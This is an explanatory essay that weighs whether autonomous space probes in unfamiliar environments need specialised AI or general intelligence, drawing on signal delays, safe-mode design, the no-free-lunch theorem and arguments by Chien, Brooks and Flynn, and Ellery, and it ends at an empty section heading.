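# Specialised versus general AI for autonomous probes in unknown environments

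## The question and the terms it needs

A space probe is an uncrewed craft or rover sent to explore a place. Controllers on Earth direct it by radio, but radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a distant probe that reports a problem waits minutes or hours for an answer, and a probe at another star would wait years. The probe must therefore make some decisions itself. People disagree about how much intelligence this requires. Competence at its own job may be enough, or a probe in an unfamiliar place may need something closer to the general intelligence of a human explorer. The answer also matters for safety, because some of the dangers that people fear from AI depend on how general a system is.

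### How long an answer takes

The one-way light time is the time a signal takes to travel between a probe and Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, controllers learned of each event more than 13 minutes after it happened, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. The delay changes as the planets move, and NASA's *Space Communications* gives a range of four to 24 minutes for Mars. But the distances it quotes, about 35 million and 250 million miles, correspond to roughly 3 and 22 minutes.

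Jupiter and its moon Europa are much farther away. IFLScience's *Why Does It Take So Long to Get to Jupiter's Moon Europa* puts Jupiter at 590 million kilometres from Earth at its closest and never more than a billion, so a signal takes between 33 and 56 minutes each way. At NASA's average distance of about 480 million miles, it takes about 43 minutes. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, is a little over four light-years away, so a signal takes more than four years each way.

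The round-trip signal time matters most for steering a probe. It limits how controllers can command a spacecraft and divide the work between the ground and the craft, as *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars* points out. A signal's round trip takes only a few seconds for the Moon, between one and two hours for Jupiter, and more than eight years for Alpha Centauri.

Some faults destroy a spacecraft long before that. The Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, carries a heat shield that must always face the Sun. The temperature outside can reach about 1,370 °C, while the instruments in the shield's shadow stay near 29 °C. If the shield swung out of place, direct sunlight would disable the craft within tens of seconds. A warning takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so even if controllers replied instantly, their correction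 would arrive about sixteen minutes after the fault began. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) explains that the probe also cannot contact the ground at all during many of its passes by the Sun.

The correction has to happen on board because controllers are, as an engineer says in a NASA video, "too far away to joystick it into place." Small light sensors sit at the edge of the shield's shadow. A tilt of more than about one degree puts at least one of them partly in sunlight, according to the sensors' manufacturer, Redwire. In the design that engineers presented at NASA's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013), the guidance software then tries to turn the spacecraft back while everything else keeps running. If the sensors register a larger angle, the spacecraft goes into safe mode.

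### Safe mode

Safe mode is a minimal, stable state in which a spacecraft waits for instructions after a fault. It usually requires the craft to turn off non-essential equipment and hold an orientation in which it has enough power, keeps a steady temperature and can still receive commands from the ground (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*).

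Waiting is the standard response to a surprise because the spacecraft can do it without working out what went wrong. Nine conditions send Parker into safe mode. Seven concern heat, sunlight or power, such as a low battery. The other two are a processor that cycles too often and a timer that runs out when no command has arrived from Earth for too long. Each condition is a symptom that could have many causes. The engineers listed the ways each component might fail and traced the effects, then grouped the failures by effect so that they could plan one response for each group. Jones and colleagues describe this as protection against "unknown unknowns," because a cause missing from the list can still trigger the response if it drains the battery or overheats the craft.

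People on Earth then do the diagnosis. The dataset that Pujari and colleagues used holds 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. They fitted the data with a Weibull distribution, a curve that reliability engineers commonly use for the time until something fails. In it, the probability that a craft has gone a time *t* without a new event is

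R(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/θ)^β]

where θ sets the time scale and β sets whether the risk rises or falls as time passes. For the gaps between events they found θ of about 228 days and β of about 0.87, which gives an average gap of 245 days. A value of β below 1 means that another event is most likely soon after the last one. Recovery took about 56 hours on average in the same family of models. Even at Jupiter the signal's round trip would account for less than two of those hours, so most of the delay presumably comes from people finding the fault and deciding what to send. At Alpha Centauri the proportions would reverse, and 56 hours of human work would sit inside a wait of more than eight years.

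Safe mode works when a stable state exists and the craft can stay in it without endangering the mission, but neither condition is guaranteed. Europa Clipper, NASA's mission to study Europa from orbit around Jupiter, is due to arrive in April 2030 and must then fire its engines for about six hours to slow down enough for Jupiter's gravity to capture it, according to JPL's *Europa Clipper Press Kit*. A craft that stopped partway through such a burn and waited two days for help could fly past the planet. Waiting close to Europa is also risky because the radiation there can quickly damage electronics. Clipper's planners keep its visits short for that reason, but a lander on the surface would not have that option.

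Relying on people also affects which missions agencies attempt. Stahl (2025) writes in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission depends on human control, and that exploration requiring quick, complicated decisions tends to stay out of reach. His example is a drone flight through a Martian cave, which no agency has tried.

### Specialised AI, general intelligence and autonomy

*Specialised AI*, which many writers call narrow AI, is competent only at a bounded set of tasks. Clear examples are the software that keeps Parker's shield facing the Sun and a program that picks out craters in photographs.

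*General intelligence* is the ability to perform or learn a broad range of tasks, including ones the designers did not foresee. It comes in degrees, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the degree at which a system matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to test for AGI and whether any existing system is close to it.

A *general-purpose model* is one trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Large language models, which interpret and produce text, are the best-known kind. Such a model need not be AGI. It may summarise a geology paper competently and still fail at a task that any field geologist finds easy.

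*Autonomy* means acting without human instruction for some period. It is separate from breadth, the range of things a system can do, and from skill, how well it does them. Everyday systems combine the three in many different ways.

| Example | Autonomy | Breadth | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High: runs for years untouched | One task | Low, though enough for the task |
| Chess program | Low: plays when someone starts a game | One game | Better than any human |
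| Mars rover | Moderate: works for hours between instructions | A bounded set, such as driving and pointing cameras | Good within that set |
| Chatbot | Low: answers when a user writes | Very broad | Uneven from task to task |
| Human explorer | High | Very broad | High in trained fields, passable in many others |

Autonomy is different from breadth, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly in a spacecraft. Soon after the Parker Solar Probe first flew past Venus, its solar arrays began to tilt themselves behind the heat shield as temperatures rose. NASA's *In First for a Spacecraft, Parker Solar Probe Autonomously Manages Heat Load* describes this as the first use of such a system. In Johns Hopkins APL's *From Ice to Fire*, an engineer on the project called Parker probably "one of the most autonomous systems ever flown." Yet adjusting a panel according to its temperature is a narrow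 task, close to what a thermostat does. A chatbot's underlying model, by contrast, has broad knowledge, and when developers connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks alone, it gains autonomy but its range of knowledge stays the same.

A probe's software is also an *embedded system*, meaning that it is part of a physical machine, senses its surroundings through that machine's sensors and acts through its motors and instruments. Its mistakes can therefore be irreversible, as when a rover drives off a ledge, whereas a user can correct a chatbot's wrong answer in the next message.

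Signal delay, then, shows that a distant probe needs autonomy. How much breadth it needs depends on what it is likely to meet.

### Two kinds of unknown

Engineers build, train and test a system for a range of environments and faults, called its *design conditions*. An *unknown environment* is one that may lie outside them. It can fall outside them in two different ways.

In the simpler case, a familiar quantity has an unknown value. A rover's designers cannot tell how steep the ground will be at every spot on its route, but they know that ground has a slope. They can fit a sensor to measure the slope, set a limit at which the rover must stop, and test the rover on ramps. If the limit is 30 degrees and the slope ahead is 35, the ground is outside the design conditions, and the software can detect this by comparing the two numbers.

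The harder way for an environment to be unknown is for it to contain a kind of thing nobody listed. A lander on Europa might meet a frost that conducts electricity and creeps into a cable joint. If its designers had allowed only for cold, radiation and rough ice, nothing in the software would refer to conductive frost. They could have spread their expectations over every possible slope, but they would have given the frost no probability because it wasn't on their list of possibilities.

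The distinction between the two is not completely clear. Familiar faults can combine in unfamiliar ways, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method of listing failures misses combinations because it takes one component at a time. Parker's engineers examined pairs of failures only in very limited cases.

Safe mode can handle some problems that nobody listed. If the frost drains the lander's battery, the low-battery response will start even if nobody thought of frost. Safe mode helps much less if the damage does not affect anything the software monitors, or if the frost keeps spreading while the lander waits. It is no help when the unlisted thing is a discovery, because a probe that retreats from everything unfamiliar will miss much of what it was sent to find.

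Software can sometimes detect such a thing without understanding it. In The Irish Times' *Mission to Mars*, Steve Chien, who led the artificial intelligence group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described searching with either a white list or a black list. The white list holds specific targets, such as sulphur, that scientists want the probe to find. The black list holds what they expect to see, and the software treats anything else as interesting. A black list can pick out an object that nobody named in advance, but it doesn't establish what the object is or what the probe should do next.

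The dispute over specialised and general AI is mostly about situations that nobody listed in advance. Few people doubt that specialised software can measure a slope and stop at a limit. One position is that a probe needs only specialised AI that is good at its own job. Chien shares this view when he remarks that a spacecraft need not know how to take a bus in Dublin. The other position is that a probe needs general intelligence if it is far enough from help or its task is open-ended enough, though these thresholds may differ between types of probe.

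## The argument that a probe needs only specialised AI

Steve Chien made the case for specialised AI in an Irish Times interview that JPL lists under 5 December 2019. He compared the needs of a spacecraft with the abilities of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who can talk with people as an equal on almost any subject. "We don't really need that in space," he said. A spacecraft has to know how its sensors work and what science people want from it, but it doesn't need to know how to take a bus in Dublin, how to book a flight or that Ireland is likely to be rainy in November.

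His example was the Mars rover that NASA launched the following year as Perseverance. He expected it to be very smart at taking images, aiming some of its instruments and rearranging its schedule when a drive took longer than planned. But he called it "quite stupid" because it couldn't hold a press conference and wouldn't know the context of its own results. He said computers already outperform people at many narrow jobs, including his own speciality of planning and scheduling, where thousands of variables affect how a spacecraft should use its energy and time.

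Chien did not set his reasoning out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A spacecraft needs only the knowledge and skills that its mission requires.
2. A mission requires a bounded set of these, such as operating the sensors, looking for what scientists want and managing energy and time.
3. Specialised software can supply that set, and does some of it better than people.
4. General intelligence would only add knowledge and skills from outside the set, such as how to catch a bus.
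5. Therefore a spacecraft needs specialised AI and does not need general intelligence.

Chien compared spaceflight with driving to support the claim that specialised software can cope. He considered a self-driving car in Dublin "quite a bit more challenging than an autonomous spacecraft." A car shares the road with people who break the rules, and it must stop for a pedestrian who steps out where there is no crossing. A spacecraft has no traffic, so it can do without much of the judgement that people use every day.

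In the same answer, though, he said that a spacecraft has the harder task in one respect, because its environment is "somewhat unknown." Space agencies want to visit Europa because they know little about it. Engineers can film a busy street for years and record thousands of pedestrians stepping into the road, but they cannot film Europa's surface from close up until a lander gets there. The comparison with driving therefore suggests that a spacecraft will meet fewer kinds of event than a car, but it does not show that engineers can list them.

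Chien also conceded that rovers lack common sense. Controllers told most spacecraft in detail what to do, and a rover that finished early sat idle. He wanted a rover to move on to its next task by itself, and to notice when a photograph was blurred and take a better one. He had similar hopes for craft like New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015 and took its images in an order the team had fixed beforehand. A smarter craft would search for small moons and plumes (geyser-like jets of material) and photograph any it found.

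This concession weakens his argument less than it might seem. A program can measure blur without knowing what a photograph is for, and engineers can train another program to recognise plumes. Such additions enlarge the set of skills a probe needs, but the set stays bounded. The argument is weaker where nobody can say in advance which skills a probe will need.

### Simple robots that react to their surroundings

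Brooks and Flynn (1989), of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* that a planetary robot could manage with much less intelligence than engineers supposed. They proposed exploring planets with large numbers of small, mass-produced robots that would act without any control from Earth. The robots would have no map of their surroundings and would not plan ahead. Each would run many simple rules that connected its sensors directly to its motors.

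Their best example was Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed less than a kilogram and took twelve weeks to build. It walked as follows:

- The control program lifts one leg.
- A raised leg automatically swings forward.
- When a leg swings forward, the other five move back a little. They are touching the ground, so the body moves forward.
- The raised leg then puts itself down, and the program lifts the next one.

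Walking needed central control only for lifting the legs in order. The researchers then added more layers of rules, which could override the earlier ones without changing them. For example, if a leg pressed hard against something before reaching its intended position, a rule moved that position closer, so the legs adapted to rough ground. They called this design the subsumption architecture because higher layers could subsume lower ones.

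The approach deals with part of the problem of unknown environments, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't rely on a map, which can be out of date. In the words of Brooks and Flynn, "the world really is a rather good model of itself." Genghis didn't need a list of the rocks it might meet, because its rule responded to pressure on the leg, whatever caused it. Safe mode likewise responds to a low battery without identifying what drained it.

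Brooks and Flynn also claimed that their robots would make missions more reliable. Simple machines have fewer parts to fail, and a robot that acts alone needs less communications equipment. Planners may keep a single large rover off steep or loose ground, even where the science is best, because it is so expensive to lose. A mission with many cheap rovers can continue after losing some. If each of ten rovers had a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all ten would fail in about one mission in a thousand. But identical robots share their weaknesses, so a conductive frost on Europa that short-circuited one of them might short-circuit them all.

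Another of their robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would take a can that a person held out, even though it had not been looking for one there. Brooks and Flynn counted this as an advantage, since the robot could benefit from lucky events it had not been programmed for. But the same reflex would presumably have closed the hand on anything else that fitted between the fingers, because a fixed reaction is useful only while its trigger indicates what the designers assumed.

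Reactions also suit some jobs better than others. A robot can try again after misplacing a foot, but if it uses up its battery in the afternoon it may not survive the night, so it has to plan ahead. Chien specialises in this kind of planning, which Brooks and Flynn deliberately left out of their robots. They agree with him that a probe doesn't need human-like intelligence, but their robots could not do the scheduling he considers essential.

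### Testing before launch

Engineers can also check specialised software more thoroughly before launch, which is an advantage for a machine that nobody can repair. In 2021, as a member of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Chien called "justified confidence" the critical issue for the wide use of AI systems and said that it required testing and verification. His remark, quoted in JPL's list, was about AI in general rather than spacecraft.

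An engineer can check a very simple system almost completely. Brooks and Flynn built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each with four sensors that detected only whether something was near. Each car therefore had 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of readings, and an engineer could try them all in an afternoon. However, the car's earlier movements might also affect its response, which would add cases.

Even specialised software can quickly become too complex to test exhaustively. Genghis ran on 57 finite state machines, small programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states. If each had only two states, there would be 2⁵⁷ combinations, or about 140 million billion. The advantage of specialised software is that engineers know what it is supposed to do, so they can list the situations that matter, decide on the right response to each and test whether the software gives it. They cannot write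 such a list for a system meant to handle situations they have not foreseen.

The contrast is greater when a program learns during the flight. Engineers have tested a program that stays fixed after launch, but one that changes itself may behave in ways they never saw. This is a drawback of putting any powerful learning system on a probe. However, tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so no test would have exposed the Europa lander to conductive frost.

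### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend specialisation for AI as a whole in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the four authors, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They argue that any real system has limited resources, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will usually do them better than one that takes on many. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, an effect known as negative transfer. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which its developers designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins.

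Planning problems can become too large to solve when a system must allow for every environment, goal and action. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a specialised agent can avoid the worst of this by restricting what it considers. A planner for a lander with one battery and three instruments has far fewer options to compare than a planner for any machine anywhere. For jobs that need several kinds of competence, Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining strong specialised agents into one system.

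They also deny that human intelligence is general. Evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and people notice the many things they can do more readily than the things they cannot. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player in history, loses to ordinary computer programs, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun made the same point in an interview with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), noting that a $30 gadget can beat a person at the game.

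When LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that he was "just plain incorrect." The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant that the brain's design can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He responded to the chess example by saying that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

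Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no human has unlimited time, memory or attention. Even if the brain could learn anything in principle, in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general." LeCun and his co-authors are right that humans are far from good at everything. Hassabis is also right that people learn to do many things evolution did not prepare them for, and the paper grants that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things." A probe's designers would want a machine that could investigate a strange frost as a good field scientist would, not one that can solve every computable problem. Neither side denies that people can learn to do that kind of investigation.

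The proposal also supports Chien less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. It proposes measuring this ability by how fast a system learns new skills. The paper favours specialised skills, but a system that could acquire such a wide range of them would have a great deal of general intelligence.

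For a probe, it matters where this learning would happen. Chien's position would hold if a broad learning system on Earth produced a finished specialist and engineers launched only the specialist. But if the probe had to learn new skills after arrival, it would need to carry the learning system.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by trying one possibility after another. Suppose that there is a finite number of possibilities, that a function *f* gives each one a value, and that an algorithm never tries the same possibility twice. After *m* tries it has seen a sequence of *m* values, written *d*. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, the theorem states that

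Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where each sum runs over every possible function *f*. In other words, if every possible problem counts equally, both algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values. Neither can be better on average.

Suppose a rover can drill at three sites, A, B and C, and each either has ice or does not. That gives eight possible maps. If all eight are equally likely, the rover finds ice on its first attempt in four of them, whichever site it drills first. In any order, it finds ice within two attempts on six maps and within three on seven, since the eighth map has no ice. Using the first result to choose the second site does not help either, because finding no ice at A does not change the odds at B or C.

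Now suppose site A lies in permanent shadow, where ice survives longer, and the true chance of ice there is 75 per cent, while it is still 50 per cent at B and C. A rover programmed to begin in the shade succeeds on its first attempt 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a rover that begins at B. The improvement comes entirely from a correct assumption about the environment. If the true chance of ice at A were 25 per cent, the same assumption would make the rover less likely to succeed on its first attempt than one that chose a site at random.

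The theorem thus gives designers a good reason to build in assumptions about the place a probe will visit, but those assumptions have to fit the environment, and they need not be narrow. For example, "look for ice where it is coldest" is a broad rule that could help on many worlds, and it would beat a program written for a single crater on the mistaken belief that its ice lay in sunlight.

The equal average does not rule out general learning systems either, because it includes every possible world without any order, where experience of one place teaches nothing about the next. In the actual universe, neighbouring patches of ground tend to be alike, and the laws of physics are the same on Europa as on Earth. A general learning system relies on these broad regularities, while a specialised program relies on more detailed ones. According to The Decoder, Hassabis acknowledges that any finite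 system must specialise to some degree in the range of problems it is learning to solve. But that range could be very wide.

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. As a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready's equation contains no energy or other limited resource. It also assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others, although the paper notes elsewhere that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. Dividing energy among tasks is still a serious concern for spacecraft, which have little power to spare.

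How narrow the assumptions should be depends on how confident the designers are about the destination. For example, a specialised probe might succeed 95 per cent of the time in the conditions its designers expected and 20 per cent of the time elsewhere, while a broader one might succeed 85 per cent of the time in the expected conditions and 60 per cent elsewhere. With these invented figures, the specialised probe is better only if the chance of meeting the expected conditions is above 80 per cent. Designers might be that confident about a well-mapped plain on Mars, but such confidence would be hard to justify for an ocean that no one has seen.

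### Irrelevant knowledge and the ability to learn

Chien's argument is incomplete because its fourth premise treats general intelligence as a store of extra knowledge and skills, most of which a spacecraft would never use, and omits the ability to learn new ones. His example of the bus shows the gap. A visitor who has never been to Dublin doesn't know how to take a bus there, but she can find out by reading the timetable, watching how other passengers pay and asking the driver where to get off. Her general intelligence lies less in what she already knew about Dublin's buses than in this ability to learn. A probe might need the same ability because its designers could not tell it everything about its destination.

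Chien could reply that specialised software can learn too. After each drive, a rover might revise its estimate of how much its wheels slip on sand, and engineers could test this kind of learning before launch. But it would not help the lander with frost in its cable joint, because the lander's software has no relevant quantity to revise.

Loading the lander with broad knowledge would not be enough either. Bouchard's (2025) summary of a Google DeepMind podcast, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, lists continual learning among the things that Hassabis considers missing. This is the ability to keep learning from each new experience, whereas current models learn mainly during occasional rounds of training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models,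 also says the ability to learn from experience is still missing. A model trained on a great deal of information about frost, wiring and buses might therefore still fail to retain what it discovered on Europa.

Knowledge and learning depend on each other, however. The visitor to Dublin learns quickly because she already understands tickets, queues and maps. LeCun makes a similar point about scientific data in his conversation with Manyika. He hopes that when an experiment yields few observations, researchers can start with a model that has already learned from many other sources and adjust it to the new data. A probe in a strange place would also have few observations, so it is difficult to decide in advance which knowledge is irrelevant. Bus timetables surely are, but facts about how salty ice conducts electricity, or how frost damages power lines on Earth, might turn out to matter. Chien's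 own list of things that a rover doesn't know includes both relevant and irrelevant knowledge. A rover doesn't need to hold a press conference, but if it understood the context of its results, it could make better choices about what to examine next.

A probe may not need a general ability to learn. Learning often requires experiments, and a lander with one damaged cable may not survive many of them. More importantly, people can do the learning from Earth as long as the probe can wait for them. A mission to Europa combines a specialised machine with scientists who have general intelligence. If the lander can stay safe for the days the scientists might need, there is little reason to build that ability into it.

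The argument for specialised AI therefore depends partly on help from Earth, and Chien has described missions without that help differently. In 2017, according to coverage that JPL lists, he said that an interstellar spacecraft would have to be "self-healing, self-aware" and able to manage any problem because it would be "pretty much on its own." Aerospace America's *Exploring Other Worlds Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 talk in which he discussed the search for life on other worlds, including planets light-years away. The magazine says this search will require new AI systems. Neither remark implies that he thinks AGI is necessary, but a craft that must repair itself and handle any problem alone needs a much larger set of skills than the Mars rover he described in Dublin.

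## The argument that distant or open-ended missions need general intelligence

Alex Ellery, who works on space robotics at Carleton University in Ottawa, thinks existing AI can largely manage the cruise between stars. But he argues in *The state of hybrid artificial intelligence for interstellar missions* (*Progress in Aerospace Sciences*, 2025) that when a craft arrives to explore another star system, "near-human level capabilities will be required for full autonomy." Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* quotes the paper's main claims.

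The summary of one of his lectures, *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, explains why the cruise is easier. Pre-programmed rules and methods like the Kalman filter could handle it. A Kalman filter estimates something that a craft can't measure exactly, such as its distance from the planned course. It predicts the value from the laws of motion, takes a measurement and combines the two:

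new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and *R* is the variance of the measurement. If the filter predicts that the craft is 100 km off course, a star sighting gives 140 km, and *P* is three times *R*, then *K* is 0.75 and the new estimate is 130 km. The method works on the way to any star because the laws of motion are the same everywhere and only the numbers are unknown. On a planet's surface, it may be unclear which quantities the probe should estimate.

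One of Ellery's reasons is that nobody on Earth could help in time, and Chien agrees. According to Aerospace America, he said in his 2025 talk that a craft would have to run its investigations at Alpha Centauri without people, after a journey that would probably take much more than 70 years. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) likewise says that sophisticated exploration of another star system requires a high level of autonomy.

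A probe can operate autonomously without general intelligence, and a communication delay does harm only if something is lost during the wait. A lander could wait nine years for scientists to decide how to study a rock, but it couldn't wait that long to deal with a leaking fuel tank. Distance therefore supports the case for general intelligence only when a task is too urgent to refer to Earth and too unpredictable for engineers to program in advance.

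### Flybys, landings and encounters

How often such tasks arise depends on the mission. Ellery (2023), in *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, divides robotic missions into three classes, all of which would travel for 50 to 100 years:

- A flyby passes through the star system without stopping.
- A mission of exploration on site slows down on arrival and searches for life.
- An encounter mission meets extraterrestrials, either living beings or their machines.

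Ellery considers it plausible that AI is good enough for flybys. Such a mission requires a great deal of autonomy but very little breadth of ability. At 12 per cent of the speed of light, a craft would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 70 minutes. It would have to find the planets and point its cameras at them without help, but would have no time to investigate anything it did not understand.

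He is unsure whether AI could manage exploration on site, because the probe would have to form scientific hypotheses and test them in an unknown environment. Software can already do much of the testing with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, the rule says

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

For example, both microbes and rocks can produce methane. If a planet with life were five times as likely to have methane as a planet without it, finding the gas would multiply the odds of life by five. If methane were equally likely either way, the odds would not change. But the rule applies only to hypotheses that the software already contains. The Europa lander's software in effect assigns odds of zero to conductive frost, and multiplying zero cannot raise it, so a person or a machine must first propose frost as an explanation.

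A specialised probe could detect that all its hypotheses fit the evidence badly and refer the question to Earth. That would be enough for a single discovery, such as a fossil, which would still be there when the answer arrived, but not for a long investigation in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a probe at Alpha Centauri lasted ten years and had to consult Earth after every experiment, it could complete only one exchange. A scientist on the spot might run hundreds of experiments in that time. This delay is probably the best reason for putting general intelligence on an interstellar probe, because it applies even when nothing goes wrong.

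Ellery says that current AI cannot support encounters with living extraterrestrials because it does not reproduce human reasoning about values, especially the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. He thinks evolution gave people this caution for good reason. However, programmers could imitate the tendency quite easily. A program that counts losses double would score an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and reject the bet. Programmers would find it much harder to specify what counts as a loss when the program meets a civilisation that nobody knows anything about. Ellery left encounters between machines for a later talk.

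### Repair without a stockroom

Ellery also argues that an expensive craft on such a long voyage must repair itself. The British Interplanetary Society's Daedalus, a 1970s design for an uncrewed flyby of Barnard's star, included repair robots called Wardens. Ellery objects that replacing broken modules assumes a stock of ready-made spares, which he considers unrealistic for a starship. His craft would instead carry about ten basic materials and make any component on demand. Alumina, for example, is a hard ceramic that can be used in cutting tools and electrical insulation, or chemically converted into aluminium for cables, radiators and structural parts. 3D printers and other machines would make the components, including their own replacement parts.

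The stockroom may be less unrealistic than he suggests. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, gives Daedalus 20 tonnes of repair shops and spare parts to maintain a 450-tonne payload for 50 years, which is less than 5 per cent of the payload's mass. At the same rate, a 500-year voyage would need 200 tonnes. Spares therefore become harder to justify as the journey lengthens, and they do not help if the probe carries no replacement for the part that breaks.

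An onboard workshop would need software to decide which part to make first, which machine to use, and what to do when two urgent jobs need the same printer. Ellery points out that this kind of scheduling is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Even on a single machine, 20 jobs can be done in more than two billion billion orders.

But a hard problem can still be a narrow one, as Chien's example of scheduling shows. Ellery himself describes the workshop as a structured environment, where the designers choose the materials and machines before launch. Damage is less predictable. If an unfamiliar dust corrodes a seal, an identical replacement will eventually leak too, so the craft needs a new design. Software can compensate for some damage without making anything, but that falls well short of inventing a better seal. The Planetary Report describes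 research showing that AI could reduce the effect a wind sensor failure would have on data from InSight, a NASA Mars lander.

Parts will also fail and need repair during the cruise, which complicates Ellery's claim that the cruise is easy. His exception for flybys assumes that the craft will not need to repair itself, which is a large assumption for a journey of 50 to 100 years.

### Learning from very little data

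A probe that met something new would have to learn about it, and Ellery doubts that neural networks could do this. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, requires large sets of examples, and these would be scarce at another star. Engineers sometimes get round a shortage with transfer learning, in which they train a network on one task and adapt it to a related one. Ellery expects this to fail when a network trained on the solar system is adapted to another planetary system, and says his own group has had trouble with the method. He adds that current networks "cannot learn from single examples," whereas people can learn to recognise a pattern from a few images.

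This is too strong as a statement about all neural networks. Large language models can pick up a pattern from one or a few examples in a user's prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, if a user invents a word, defines it and uses it once, the model will often use it correctly in a new sentence. According to Universe Today, Ellery was mainly discussing other kinds of network, so his complaint may still hold for the image classifiers and control systems he had in mind.

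In-context learning does not resolve the question for a probe, because it depends on extensive earlier training. A model that learns an invented word already knows a great deal about how words work. It might do equally well with a written description of conductive frost, because it already has the concepts of frost and conduction. Raw readings from a sensor never before used on such a substance would be a harder test. The model would also lose what it had learned once the example left its working text, unless the software saved it.

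Ellery's remaining reason is that problems grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of the environment, meaning the separate quantities needed to describe it. If each quantity can take ten values, three quantities give 10³ = 1,000 situations a probe might face, and twenty give 10²⁰. A probe that sampled one situation every second would need about three trillion years to try all 10²⁰.

No human explorer could try every combination either. People and programs both cope by treating most quantities as irrelevant, or by treating the effect of each as independent of the others. If twenty quantities acted independently, 20 × 10 = 200 observations would cover them. Designers can build in such an assumption when they know the environment, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend for specialised agents. The exponential growth supports the case for general intelligence only when designers don't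 know the environment, because the probe then has to work out for itself which quantities matter.

### Combining rules with neural networks

Ellery proposes combining two older approaches to AI. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules, such as "if the battery is low and the sun is down, switch off the heater." Engineers can read the rules and predict what the program will do, but the program fails when a situation doesn't fit them. Neural networks adapt to new data, but even their builders struggle to explain how they reach a result. A hybrid would begin with rules and improve them by learning.

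Among the many hybrids he reviews, Ellery finds the knowledge-based artificial neural network particularly promising. Engineers build it in stages:

1. They turn each rule into a unit of a network. If a rule has two conditions, each can add 1 to the unit's total, with a threshold of 1.5, so that the unit responds only when both hold.
2. They add spare units and weak random connections, which give the network room to discover relationships that the rules left out.
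3. They train the network on new data, which changes the strengths of the connections.
4. They extract revised rules from the trained network. A unit with three conditions and a threshold of 1.5, for example, has become the rule "respond when at least two of these three are true."

The initial rules let the network start with less data, and Ellery values them for keeping later learning within bounds. Those bounds also limit how far the network can depart from what its designers knew. If none of its inputs registers conductivity, it cannot learn that a frost conducts, even with spare units. The network is a more adaptable specialist, and Ellery does not claim that anyone has yet built a hybrid with near-human abilities. He attributes this gap to the "narrow specialist capabilities" of existing methods and the lack of a deep understanding of how intelligence works, including in people.

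In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) does not expect language models to provide the general intelligence that distant missions need. He argues that they suit the human social world but not the wider physical one, because they don't learn by sensing and acting. He prefers hybrid systems for starships because engineers can ground the symbols these systems use, which means tying a word like "ice" to what the machine registers when it drills into ice.

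### Messengers and self-replicating probes

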